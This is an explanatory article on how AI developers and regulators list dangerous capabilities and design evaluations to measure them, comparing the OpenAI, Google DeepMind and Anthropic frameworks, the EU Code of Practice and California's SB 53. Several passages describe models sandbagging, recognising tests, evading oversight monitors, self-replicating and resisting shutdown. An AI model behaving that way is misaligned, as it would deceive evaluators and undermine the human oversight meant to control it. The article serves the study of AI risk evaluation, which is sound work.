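# Lists of dangerous AI capabilities and the tests that measure them

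## Naming a dangerous capability and measuring one

In the literature on artificial intelligence (AI) safety, a dangerous capability is something a model can do that would make a specified severe harm more likely or larger, either because people misuse the model or because the model acts against its operators' intentions. Developers, regulators and researchers publish lists of these capabilities, which typically include help with biological weapons and offensive hacking. Capability evaluation means testing whether a particular model can do a particular thing. The two are easy to confuse because a listed capability usually leads to a test, and people then quote the test score as if it were the capability itself.

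Biological weapons illustrate the difference between naming a dangerous capability and measuring one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for managing the most severe risks of its models, lists the capability of giving a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. A test, by contrast, is something like a set of virology questions with an answer key.

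The entry is a causal claim, and it is true only if there are people who would attempt such a weapon but fail, or never start, because they lack the knowledge. The model must also give them help they could not have got otherwise (OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021). And the obstacles a model cannot remove, such as obtaining materials, must not stop all of these people. Evidence on these conditions comes from the history of attempted attacks, from biosecurity specialists, and from trials in which novices work through a safe simulation of the process with and without a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, calls these trials threat simulation assessments in *Frontier Capability Assessments*.

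The question set supports a claim about measurement, namely that a model's score reflects how much virology it knows and can apply. Evidence for that claim comes from checking whether the answer key is correct, whether the model saw the answers in training, whether the score holds up when someone rewords the questions, and whether a low score comes from ignorance or from a refusal to answer. Virologists can help assess both this claim and the claim that a lack of written knowledge is what holds attackers back. But a specialist in why past attacks failed may know nothing about leaked test data, and a specialist in testing may have no view on what holds attackers back.

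### What "capability" means

Claims about what models can do are common, but the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) observed in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that hardly anyone had asked what such claims mean. They propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". More precisely, there must be some set of background conditions (the prompt, the sampling settings, the surrounding software) in which, across many instances of the task, the model's output succeeds whenever the best explanation of that output is that the model was aiming at the task.

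"Trying" here implies no will or intention. Harding and Sharadin offer a behavioural test for it, using addition as an example. Asked for 23 + 34, a model answers 57. If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and stay the same when the question is reworded as "what is the sum of 23 and 34?". A model told to always output 57 also answers the original question correctly, but it still answers 57 when the numbers change. Its correct answer was a coincidence, so the evaluator should discard it before scoring.

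With coincidences out of the way, the success rate that a tester observes splits into two factors:

P(success) = P(model tries) × P(success, given that it tries)

Suppose a model that usually refuses questions about weapons attempts 10 out of 200 and gets 9 right. Its raw score is 4.5%, but it succeeds on 90% of the questions it attempts. The second figure is the relevant one for capability, although ten attempts are too few to be strong evidence and may all come from one easy part of the subject. Harding and Sharadin use the same distinction between trying and succeeding to explain what safety training does. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of teaching a model to refuse harmful requests, makes the model far less likely to try, but for most capabilities its success rate when it does try stays about the same. Clever prompts or a little further training can bring the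 behaviour back. A content filter that blocks harmful outputs likewise hides the underlying model's capability.

The account has trouble with a hypothetical model trained so thoroughly against a task that no prompt could get it to try. Most people would say the model had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin therefore require that some action practically available to the model would lead to success. No such model exists for now, and an evaluator who can restore the behaviour with a little further training has no reason to treat a refusal as an inability.

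Propensity is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) separated dangerous capability evaluations from alignment evaluations, which test for propensities such as resisting shutdown or pursuing goals that neither the developer nor the user supplied. Risk is the likelihood and size of a harm, and it depends on capability and propensity together with who has access, which safeguards are in place and how well the rest of the world can absorb an attack. Shevlane and colleagues proposed a rule of thumb that sets most of these factors aside and treats a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned.

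An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or how well. Elicitation means drawing out the model's full ability during that test, through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. In terms of the two factors above, some elicitation gets the model to try and some makes it succeed more often when it does. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, adds the best supporting software OpenAI has, and still treats the result of any single round as a lower bound. Capability claims in the announcements that follow are also conditional. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI stated that "with the right tools and access" its model Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems. The statement does not cover how often Astra would do so unasked.

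Harding and Sharadin's conditional account covers what models can do and sets aside what people can do with them. A model that could not create malware alone might still help an inexperienced programmer create it. OpenAI's biology entry concerns a novice who gets this kind of help, so even a perfect measurement of the model's own knowledge would not establish what the novice could do with the model's help.

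### Two tasks in the documents

The people who write lists and tests mostly separate naming a dangerous capability from measuring it in their written work. Shevlane and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes, published a table of nine dangerous capabilities, which they called non-exhaustive.

| Capability | What it could include |
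|---|---|
| Cyber-offense | Finding and exploiting flaws in systems, evading detection, planting subtle bugs in code |
| Deception | Constructing believable falsehoods, predicting their effect on a person, keeping track of what to withhold |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shaping beliefs, even towards untruths; getting people to do what they otherwise would not |
| Political strategy | The social modelling and planning needed to gain influence among many actors |
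| Weapons acquisition | Gaining access to existing weapons, helping to build new ones, making discoveries that unlock novel ones |
| Long-horizon planning | Making plans of many dependent steps and adapting them in unfamiliar settings |
| AI development | Building or adapting AI systems, speeding up people who build dual-use ones |
| Situational awareness | Telling training, testing and deployment apart; knowledge of itself and its surroundings |
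| Self-proliferation | Escaping its environment, earning money, buying computing power, running other AI systems |

Most of these capabilities are useful for attacking or influencing people. A few, such as situational awareness, are included because they would help a misaligned model evade oversight. The list leaves out general skills such as understanding text, although these would also help an attacker. The paper predicts that the riskiest situations will involve several capabilities in combination. The list is based on reasoning about harm, which the paper defines on a large scale, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

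Their plan for building tests is in another part of the paper and rests on other considerations. They wanted tests that span a wide range of difficulty, so that researchers could watch a capability approach a danger point, and tests that reveal hidden abilities and can rule out a model that deliberately performs well for the examiner. They had few examples in 2023. The Alignment Research Center had tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation; OpenAI and outside testers had tried GPT-4 on hacking and on buying certain chemicals; Google DeepMind was working on a game in which a model must get an unsuspecting person to say a chosen word. None of these examples tested political strategy, although it was listed in the table. Its description did mention high scores in forecasting competitions, so the definition already included a possible measurement.

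Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, gives the two tasks a chapter each, "Deciding where to focus" and "Measuring capabilities". The first explains how OpenAI draws on internal research, outside experts, industry bodies and the US government to decide which capabilities could lead to severe harm. The second covers automated tests, which OpenAI describes as measuring proxies, and slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies, that check whether the proxies can be trusted. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way.

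The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) covers how developers choose risks and set thresholds, but leaves methods of evaluating specific risks to other reports. Google DeepMind (2025) also treats identifying risks, analysing a model's capabilities and deciding whether a risk is acceptable as separate parts of its assessment.

Naming a dangerous capability and measuring it are not entirely separate, and some of the overlap is sensible. One of OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a capability closely is that someone can measure it, so the state of testing affects which capabilities are listed. The threat model, an account of who could cause which harm and how, also affects the tests, because OpenAI wants them to approximate what the adversary it describes could get out of the AI model. If OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, the numerical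 parameters that anyone could then train further, its testers should train the model further too. Testers therefore need to know who the attacker is before deciding how much effort to put into drawing out a capability.

### When the entry or the test is wrong

Here, a list entry is sound if its causal claim is true, and a test is valid if its score varies with the capability it is supposed to measure. An entry can be sound even if its test is invalid, and vice versa.

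A test can be invalid even when the capability it is meant to measure belongs on the list, as when novices really would gain from a model that can troubleshoot laboratory work but the test measures that ability badly. The score is too low if the model refuses, if it deliberately underperforms (evaluators call this sandbagging), or if the testers do not yet know how to get the best from it. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers found that prompting it to reason in steps could raise its performance significantly; earlier tests had missed that ability. The score is too high if the model has memorised the answers. Harding and Sharadin cite work by other researchers who found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard dataset for testing reasoning about cause and effect. A developer who trusts a score that is too low releases a dangerous model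 without safeguards, and one who trusts a score that is too high restricts a model that is less able than it looks. A better test would correct either error, but further thought about terrorism would not.

An unsound entry with a valid test is harder to notice, because the test's scores are accurate. If a lack of materials and practical skill stopped every novice, and written knowledge made no difference, a careful virology exam would still measure virology knowledge accurately, but it would not measure the risk of an attack. OpenAI's remarks on nuclear weapons point to a real case of this problem. The company notes that basic design information is public, but a working weapon also takes classified expertise, fissile material and specialised equipment. A model could answer every question in a nuclear physics exam without removing those obstacles. OpenAI did not conclude that the capability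 was harmless, and it kept nuclear and radiological threats under study. An unsound entry wastes effort and restricts legitimate work, since the biology that helps an attacker also helps people who develop drugs. Precise scores can make matters worse by making the entry seem better supported than it is.

When developers test for the wrong capability and also measure it badly, they can still make the right decision by luck. For example, a model may score low on a poor test of an irrelevant ability, be released, and cause no harm. If the next model scores higher, nobody can tell whether it is more able, more dangerous, both or neither. Fixing only the test would produce an accurate measurement of an irrelevant ability. Trials that compare novices with and without a model are useful here because they avoid some of the assumptions behind both the choice of capability and the test. The Frontier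 Model Forum makes this point about its threat simulations, which do not depend on experts having guessed correctly which skill is the bottleneck.

Even a sound entry with a valid test invites overconfidence. A valid high score shows that a model has a capability, but the risk also depends on safeguards and access. A valid low score goes out of date as people find better tools and prompts. Shevlane and colleagues listed overtrust in evaluations among the dangers of the method itself, and they also listed unknown threat models, which are routes to harm that nobody has thought of. Even excellent tests for the existing entries offer little protection against these, because the capability involved is not on the list.

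### Whether a capability is only what its test measures

All of this assumes that a capability is separate from the test that measures it. A sceptic can reply that researchers observe only outputs and scores, never the capability itself, and that "the model knows virology" is shorthand for "the model does well on virology questions". If so, it makes no sense to ask whether a test measures the capability, and the name of a capability refers to nothing until a test for it exists.

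Some recent technical definitions define capability by performance on tasks. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) starts from the probability P(q) that a model solves a task q within a computation budget. A task is out of the model's reach if P(q) is practically zero, and within its capability if P(q) reaches a set level δ, which is meant to exclude lucky guesses. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items. These definitions are practical, and they let researchers avoid much of the argument about what goes on inside a model.

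The sceptic's view has a problem when two tests of one capability disagree. Harding and Sharadin describe such a case from research on whether language models can tell that one sentence follows from another. The model BERT scored well on the standard tests, but its performance fell when researchers wrote new examples in which simple shortcuts, such as looking for shared words, lead to the wrong answer. On the sceptic's view these results don't conflict, because BERT has the capability that the old test measures and lacks the one that the new test measures. But the researchers had learned that the old test rewarded the shortcuts, and the new examples were better evidence because they separated the shortcuts from the inference. The new test can be better than the old one only if both are tests of the same thing.

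The sceptic can instead define the capability as performance over every relevant task and condition, rather than as any single score. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* goes some way towards this view, since it does not define a capability by a benchmark's name or treat a single failed item as a missing capability. This position is much stronger, but it concedes that a capability is distinct from any test of it. Any actual test then samples a larger range of behaviour, and the sample can be good or bad. Psychologists call the property of a good sample construct validity, and one common check for it is whether different tests of the same ability agree.

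No behavioural test can distinguish two capabilities that produce the same behaviour in all conditions, such as real understanding of language and a flawless imitation of it. Harding and Sharadin concede that this is true of their own test. The limit hardly matters for lists of dangerous capabilities, because a flawless imitation of expert help would be as useful to an attacker as real expert help.

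The sceptic's view would also make the most worrying entries meaningless. Harding and Sharadin point out that most capabilities have no benchmark and that some may never get one. One example is the synthesis of novel pathogens, where it could be dangerous to train a model that might succeed. People can still argue sensibly about whether a model could do it, based on its performance on related tasks, but only if the entry is specific enough. The sceptic can fairly complain that some entries are too vague. Harding and Sharadin always define a capability relative to some choice of what counts as success, and an entry that consists only of the words "political strategy" leaves that choice open. Two laboratories could build tests for it with completely conflicting results, and neither would have grounds for calling the other's test worse.

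## What the current lists contain

Shevlane and other researchers proposed a list of nine dangerous capabilities in 2023. Developers and lawmakers have since written their own lists, which companies use to decide what to test before they release a model.

OpenAI's list dates from April 2025. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a planned rewrite, but two weeks later OpenAI still used the existing framework's cybersecurity threshold to classify Astra. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the fourth version in two years. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and was the fifth that year.

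Two of the other lists have a legal purpose. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a risk management framework in July 2025, which the laboratory used to choose seven areas for testing models.

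| List | Date | Main entries |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | April 2025 | Tracked: biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement. Research: long-range autonomy; sandbagging; autonomous replication and adaptation; undermining safeguards; nuclear and radiological |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; cyber; harmful manipulation (exploratory); acceleration and automation of machine learning research; stealth and situational awareness |
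| Anthropic, version 3.4 | July 2026 | Entries include chemical and biological weapons, automation of AI research and, in the accompanying risk report, misalignment in high-stakes settings |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Four specified risks: CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation. A longer list of capabilities, propensities and affordances |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Catastrophic risk: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds |
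| Shanghai AI Laboratory | July 2025 | Cyber offence; biological and chemical; persuasion and manipulation; autonomous AI research; strategic deception and scheming; self-replication; collusion between AI systems |

The two documents that use the word "tracked" define it differently. OpenAI gives its tracked categories the most attention, measuring them at every major release and preparing safeguards in advance. Its research categories are areas where it cannot yet measure the risk rigorously, or where a capability causes no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against other harms. Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels are the lower of two tiers, below its Critical Capability Levels, and cover risks that are significant but less than severe.

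Anthropic's list is harder to find in one place because some of the detail about the dangers it watches for is in its risk reports. The company has published these reports regularly since February 2026, and they cover all its deployed models (Anthropic, 2026).

### Four kinds of entry

The table contains several kinds of entry. Some name a field in which harm could occur, such as biology. Others name a general skill, an ability that would matter if a model escaped its operators' control, or an outcome such as a number of deaths. The kind of entry affects how hard it is to build a test for it.

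Biology, chemistry and cybersecurity are fields of harm that testers can start on fairly quickly, because each has specialists, textbooks and a history of real attacks to learn from. In cybersecurity, a computer can also often check whether an exploit got into the target. Biology has no safe equivalent, because testers can't ask a model to help finish a real weapon and see whether it works. They have to use a proxy task, a safe or simpler task that stands in for the dangerous one.

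A field of harm such as "biological" covers everything from answering a textbook question to designing a new pathogen, and a model may be good at one and poor at the other. Some developers break the field into scenarios. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes and compares twelve company policies. One of them, Meta's, has separate scenarios for small groups of limited skill carrying out complex laboratory protocols, for well-resourced experts scaling up production of a dangerous agent, and for groups with extensive resources developing a new one. Testing whether novices can follow a protocol gives a developer little evidence about whether experts could design a new agent.

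A broad entry also lets developers use tests of one part of a field to judge the rest. OpenAI has a single category for biological and chemical threats, but it prioritizes biological tests and uses them as the indicator for both, because biological threats could be more severe. This is a reasonable use of limited effort, but it could miss a model that was unusually good at chemistry but not at biology.

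Long-horizon planning and tool use are general skills. They are the easiest entries to test because an evaluator can give a model a long software project and see how far it gets, with no dangerous material involved. It is harder to say what the score means for safety. A model that can do a week's work unaided is more useful for both crime and legitimate work, and there is no obvious length of task at which serious harm becomes likely.

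Self-replication and evading oversight matter mainly if a model escapes control. OpenAI defines autonomous replication and adaptation as the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm. Testers can divide much of this into steps, such as copying files to another machine or renting a server, and check each step in a closed environment. It is harder to judge whether a model could complete the whole process, because a model that can do each step separately may fail to do them in sequence, and the closed environment may lack the obstacles or opportunities of the real world. The Frontier Model Forum observes that autonomous behaviour, unlike weapons and hacking, has no historical precedent and no established method of assessment.

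OpenAI's definition covers only replication that causes severe harm without using capabilities from the tracked categories. A model that spread by hacking into other companies' servers would therefore belong at least partly under cybersecurity. This avoids counting the same danger twice, but testers have to decide which methods of replication to leave out, and hacking is one of the more obvious ways for a model to gain access to computers.

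The results of such tests also depend on the oversight the model faces. Google DeepMind defines stealth as the ability to get around "basic oversight mechanisms". A model that evades a weak monitor might fail against a strong one, so a score obtained with one monitor does not carry over to another. A model reaches the threshold when the company can no longer rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control. To show that a model is below the threshold, the company needs evidence that it would not do this, and a few failed attempts by the model are weak evidence.

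Some entries in this group combine capability with propensity. OpenAI describes both sandbagging and undermining safeguards in terms of "ability and propensity". A tester can measure the ability by telling a model to underperform and seeing whether anyone notices. This does not show whether the model would underperform without instructions, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI plans to respond to sandbagging by finding a way to draw out the hidden ability or, failing that, by assuming a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored.

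Anthropic assesses misalignment through an argument in which tests are only one part. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims about misalignment in high-stakes settings. The first is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and later claims cover the expected harm from known misalignment and the chance that the company has missed some. The report lists several limitations, including that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. Such an argument can include evidence that no single score would capture, but it is harder for outsiders to check than a test result.

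Outcomes, such as a number of deaths or an amount of damage, are the hardest kind of entry to test directly. Developers can't measure them by experimenting on a model, so they have to estimate them, and much of the estimate concerns things outside the model, such as how many people would attempt an attack. However, an outcome can cover routes to disaster that no list of capabilities mentions.

SB 53 mainly uses this approach. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law counts only harm that results from the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be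 a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it. A financial crash caused by many people following the same bad advice from a model would probably not qualify, however large the losses.

California's statute defines the harm that matters but leaves each large developer to work out which capabilities could lead to it. In a provision that METR reproduces, the statute requires each of these developers to describe the thresholds it uses to assess "whether a frontier model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk".

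The amount of harm that qualifies varies widely between documents. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Frontier Model Forum found no standard figure among developers and gave tens of billions of dollars as an example of large-scale damage. It also cited the United Kingdom's National Risk Register, which counts an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage. An attack that killed 200 people with a model's expert help would meet California's definition but fall well below OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI says its other safety measures cover many harms below that threshold.

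AI research appears on all four of the lists written by developers or laboratories, and a single entry for it can cover both an ability and an effect. OpenAI gives two alternative indicators that a model has reached its upper threshold for self-improvement. The leading indicator is the ability to perform as a research agent that is better than human scientists. The lagging indicator is an effect: for several months, progress between generations of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Google DeepMind also has a threshold that a model reaches only once someone has used it to speed up AI progress substantially, and the company may judge this from its own rate of progress as well as from tests.

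An effect of this kind is more convincing than a score on a set of research problems, because there is no need to argue about whether the problems resemble real research. But it appears late, and someone still has to define it. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that its own threshold meant doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities. Readers had pointed out that the earlier wording could also have meant doubling researchers' productivity, which could be much easier to reach.

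### How the EU Code arranges its lists

Appendix 1 of the EU Code's safety and security chapter contains two lists that are easy to confuse. The shorter one specifies four systemic risks that every developer who signs the chapter must assess: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Most of these are fields of harm in the sense used above, but loss of control is closer to an outcome.

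The longer list sorts sources of systemic risk into three groups. The capabilities include offensive cyber skills and the automation of AI research, as well as long-horizon planning, learning new tasks, using tools, processing several kinds of media and controlling physical systems. The propensities include misalignment with human intentions, a tendency to make things up, and a disregard for legal duties, which the Code calls "lawlessness". The third group contains affordances and other circumstances, such as the number of users. Affordances are features of a model's situation that affect what it can do, such as its access to tools and the degree of human oversight. This grouping resembles Shevlane and colleagues' account of risk.

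Signatories must assess each of the four specified risks. They use the longer list to look for further systemic risks and to work out how a risk might come about. The Code requires developers to set limits for systemic risks, but not for every item on the longer list, such as tool use. Under Measure 4.1, which METR reproduces, signatories must set tiers for each systemic risk that "are defined in terms of model capabilities, and may additionally incorporate model propensities". The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the model's present level.

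Under this last requirement, a developer cannot stop measuring once a model has passed every planned tier. The developer must describe a worse level that the model has not reached, which gives testers something to look for next.

The rules for testing, in Appendix 3, cover how rigorous an evaluation must be, how hard the evaluators must try to draw out a model's abilities, what expertise and resources they need, and when independent outsiders should take part. These rules apply to evaluations in general and do not pair each capability in Appendix 1 with a test. A developer could satisfy them with a few thorough evaluations of cyberattacks and never score the model separately for planning. A capability's inclusion in the Code's longer list therefore does not mean that a test for it is required or that one exists.

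In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, its Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices match the requirements of the Code and SB 53. The areas it names include the four risks that the Code specifies: cyber offence, CBRN risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company's own Preparedness Framework does not track manipulation and has no category called loss of control. OpenAI therefore has two public lists, one for its own decisions and one for regulators, and whether it "covers" manipulation depends on which list the reader consults.

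### Why general skills are hard to list

Lists of dangerous capabilities are useful partly because they single out some models and uses for special treatment. General skills such as planning or reasoning are bad criteria for this, because every good new model would soon cross any threshold a developer set, whatever its intended use. Safeguards would also be a problem, because a model that refused to make plans would be of little use to anyone, whereas most customers will never notice if a developer blocks detailed questions about pathogens.

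Shevlane and colleagues left out skills such as understanding text because they are useful to nearly everyone. They did include long-horizon planning, which is also widely useful. It is hard to draw a sharp line between the two, but they seem to have judged that planning contributes more to the worst scenarios than reading does.

The case for listing general skills is that they make the other listed capabilities more dangerous. Suppose a model can find security flaws but loses track of its task after an hour. A later version that knows no more about security but can stay on task for a week might be able to carry out a whole attack. A developer who tested only security knowledge would see no difference between the two versions.

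Google DeepMind treats agency, tool use, reasoning and scientific understanding as "cross-cutting capabilities". These have no thresholds of their own; the company evaluates them when it assesses each listed risk. After further training a model, it uses general benchmarks, among other things, to judge whether the new version is meaningfully more capable than the last one it fully assessed. If so, the company may run lighter versions of its tests for the listed dangers.

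OpenAI instead narrows the skill to something harmful. Its category of long-range autonomy covers a sequence of actions long enough to carry out one of its serious threat scenarios, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. The definition includes deceiving people where the plan calls for it. An office assistant that works for days on a report would not qualify. The drawback is that the test becomes as difficult as the scenario, because a long but harmless task no longer measures exactly what the entry describes.

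The EU Code lists general skills as sources of risk but sets no thresholds for them, which is closer to Google DeepMind's approach. Both approaches seem preferable to a threshold on planning itself, since they take the skill into account without treating every capable model as dangerous. But they leave more to judgement, because neither gives a rule for how much an improvement in planning should change the assessment of a model whose knowledge of biology has stayed the same.

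### Where the lists agree

In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum reported an emerging consensus on three domains: CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. All its members at the time had frameworks that covered at least two of the three. The finding concerned only Forum members, while METR's survey that December included companies outside the Forum.

Of the twelve policies whose threat models METR recorded, eleven mention biological or chemical weapons. The exception is Cohere's, which concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. Ten name cyberattacks or cyber weapons, or eleven if Cohere's entry on malware counts. The policies agree less on autonomy. Six cover automated AI research, and a few others refer to loss of control. Meta, a member of the Forum, listed only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks.

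The label "advanced autonomous behaviour" covers both the worry that a model might pursue aims that conflict with those of its operators and the worry that AI systems might improve themselves faster than anyone can oversee. A company could take one seriously and dismiss the other. In 2025 OpenAI split its "model autonomy" category into self-improvement, long-range autonomy and autonomous replication, partly because self-improvement needed different evaluations. Only self-improvement became a tracked category. Shanghai AI Laboratory, by contrast, tested for self-replication alongside cyber offence and biology.

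Companies differ even on which CBRN threats they cover. Google DeepMind puts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons under one threshold. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical threats but keeps nuclear and radiological ones among its research categories, and Meta's published entry does not mention nuclear or radiological threats. Two companies that both say they cover weapons of mass destruction can therefore disagree on whether a model's knowledge of nuclear engineering should ever delay its release.

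The lists disagree more openly about manipulation. It is one of the EU Code's four specified risks, and Google DeepMind added a threshold for it in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). Five months earlier, by contrast, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) said that OpenAI would handle persuasion outside the framework, through rules on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

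## Criteria for listing a capability

The disagreement between OpenAI and Google DeepMind over manipulation is partly about how dangerous persuasive models are and partly about what qualifies a capability for a list. OpenAI set out five criteria when it revised its framework in April 2025. A capability becomes a tracked category if it creates a risk that meets all five. Two months later, the Frontier Model Forum described four features of the risks that its members' frameworks are meant to address.

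| OpenAI's criterion | What it requires | The Forum's nearest feature |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI leads to a severe harm | Credibility: a credible pathway to extreme harm, even if the harm is unlikely |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for the harm | None |
| Severe | A plausible threat model ends in thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Severity and scale |
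| Net new | Without frontier AI, existing tools (those of 2021, for example) could not bring about the outcome at that scale, by that actor or for that cost | Heightened marginal risk: the model is more than an equally effective alternative to tools such as search engines |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists | Velocity and irreversibility |

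OpenAI applies the criteria to individual risks, and a category qualifies if it contains one risk that meets them all. Cybersecurity can be on the list because of its worst scenarios, although most hacking does far less damage. The result depends on how broad the category is. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) put all CBRN threats in a single category, which would probably have met the new criteria because of biological threats alone. Once OpenAI considered nuclear weapons separately, they had to meet the criteria on their own.

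None of the five criteria sets a minimum probability. The Frontier Model Forum defends including unlikely scenarios when the harm would be catastrophic, but concedes that developers have limited evidence about how such harms would come about and warns them against becoming too speculative. Developers can therefore apply the "plausible" criterion strictly or loosely. OpenAI applied it fairly loosely to AI self-improvement, which it judged plausible while describing the possible consequences as "hard-to-predict".

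"Net new" also covers an old crime such as hacking if a model lets a less capable attacker commit it, or makes it much larger or cheaper. OpenAI compares every model with the same fixed baseline. If it compared each model with the previous one, a series of small improvements could add up to a large danger without any single model seeming to add much. The Forum calls this "risk creep" when it discusses how developers decide that a model is safe enough to release. If another company releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protections, OpenAI would keep the capability on its list but may relax its own protections, provided that it announces the change, judges that overall risk will not meaningfully rise and stays more protective than the competitor.

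The last criterion reflects what a company can do once a harm has begun. The company can wait for evidence before responding to damage that builds slowly and can be reversed, but only precautions taken in advance will help if the damage is immediate or permanent.

OpenAI acknowledges Meta's framework as a partial source for its own criteria, and Zvi Mowshowitz's critical review, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, traces the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion to Meta. To build its list, Meta starts with a set of catastrophic outcomes, develops threat scenarios for each, and identifies the capabilities an attacker would need from the model. Its thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios.

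The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* objected that the meaning of "uniquely" was unclear and that Meta had considered only misuse by people. On a strict reading, a model would not uniquely enable an attack if a competitor's model could give the same help, however dangerous both were. OpenAI's fixed baseline avoids this problem. Meta's later *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* may address the complaint about misuse, because it refers to "threat scenarios involving human threat actors", which implies there are also scenarios without them.

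Holden Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) proposes six possible future capabilities, chosen because they could deserve advance preparation and pre-commitments to avoid catastrophic risks. A tripwire here is a capability whose arrival triggers a response that a company has already promised. Like OpenAI's last criterion, this standard favours dangers where a late response would allow serious harm. It also indirectly requires measurement, because a company can't keep its promise unless someone can tell that the capability has arrived.

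### Two routes to a candidate

Candidate capabilities have to be identified before criteria can be applied to them. The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways to identify candidates and recommends combining the two.

An analyst can start from a catastrophe, such as a biological attack, and work out what AI would add. OpenAI's tests divide the creation of a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The analyst looks for stages at which an attacker would fail without help, then considers whether a model could provide that help. A model might well explain why a laboratory procedure keeps failing, but it can't provide a sample of a virus. The resulting entry is fairly specific, such as helping a novice carry out a known procedure, and it specifies both the attacker and the harm.

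Alternatively, the analyst can start from what models can do, or will soon be able to do, and work forward to the harm. Suppose a new model is much better than the last one at finding flaws in software. The analyst considers who would want to exploit those flaws, which systems they could break into, and how much damage they could do.

Starting from catastrophes keeps the focus on severe harms, but it limits the search to disasters that people have already imagined, many of which involve a human attacker with a familiar weapon. Starting from capabilities can reveal harms with no precedent, but nearly everything a general-purpose model does has some conceivable misuse, and nobody has time to trace the consequences of each one. An analyst may stop too early, at a harm that is real but small, or fill the gaps with guesses to reach a large one. For example, language models can clearly write persuasive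 text, but the steps from there to thousands of deaths are much harder to trace.

The Forum lists expert consultations and surveys, workshops, tabletop exercises, forecasting studies and historical comparisons among the methods researchers use for both routes. It says little about their weaknesses, though some are fairly clear. Experts can identify the hardest step of an attack, but usually only in their own field, and a virologist may misjudge how much patient teaching would help a beginner. Workshops that bring together biosecurity specialists and AI researchers help with this, but participants no longer give independent opinions after hearing one another's views.

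In a tabletop exercise, participants play the people involved in a crisis and talk through what they would do. This can expose a step everyone had overlooked, but it gives little idea of how likely the crisis is, because the organisers chose the scenario. Forecasting studies estimate when a capability will arrive and what effect it will have. But forecasters learn by finding out how earlier forecasts turned out, and catastrophes are too rare to give them much practice. The Forum notes that numerical estimates of severe AI risks often come from expert consultation, because there is little historical data. Several methods can therefore agree simply because they drew on the same few experts.

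Some developers also study how people use their released models and consult experts in fields that the lists do not cover. This could identify candidate capabilities that people in a workshop would not think of.

### Cybersecurity and nuclear weapons under OpenAI's criteria

OpenAI has not published a score for each category on each criterion. Its framework includes reasons for only some decisions, so parts of what follows are inference.

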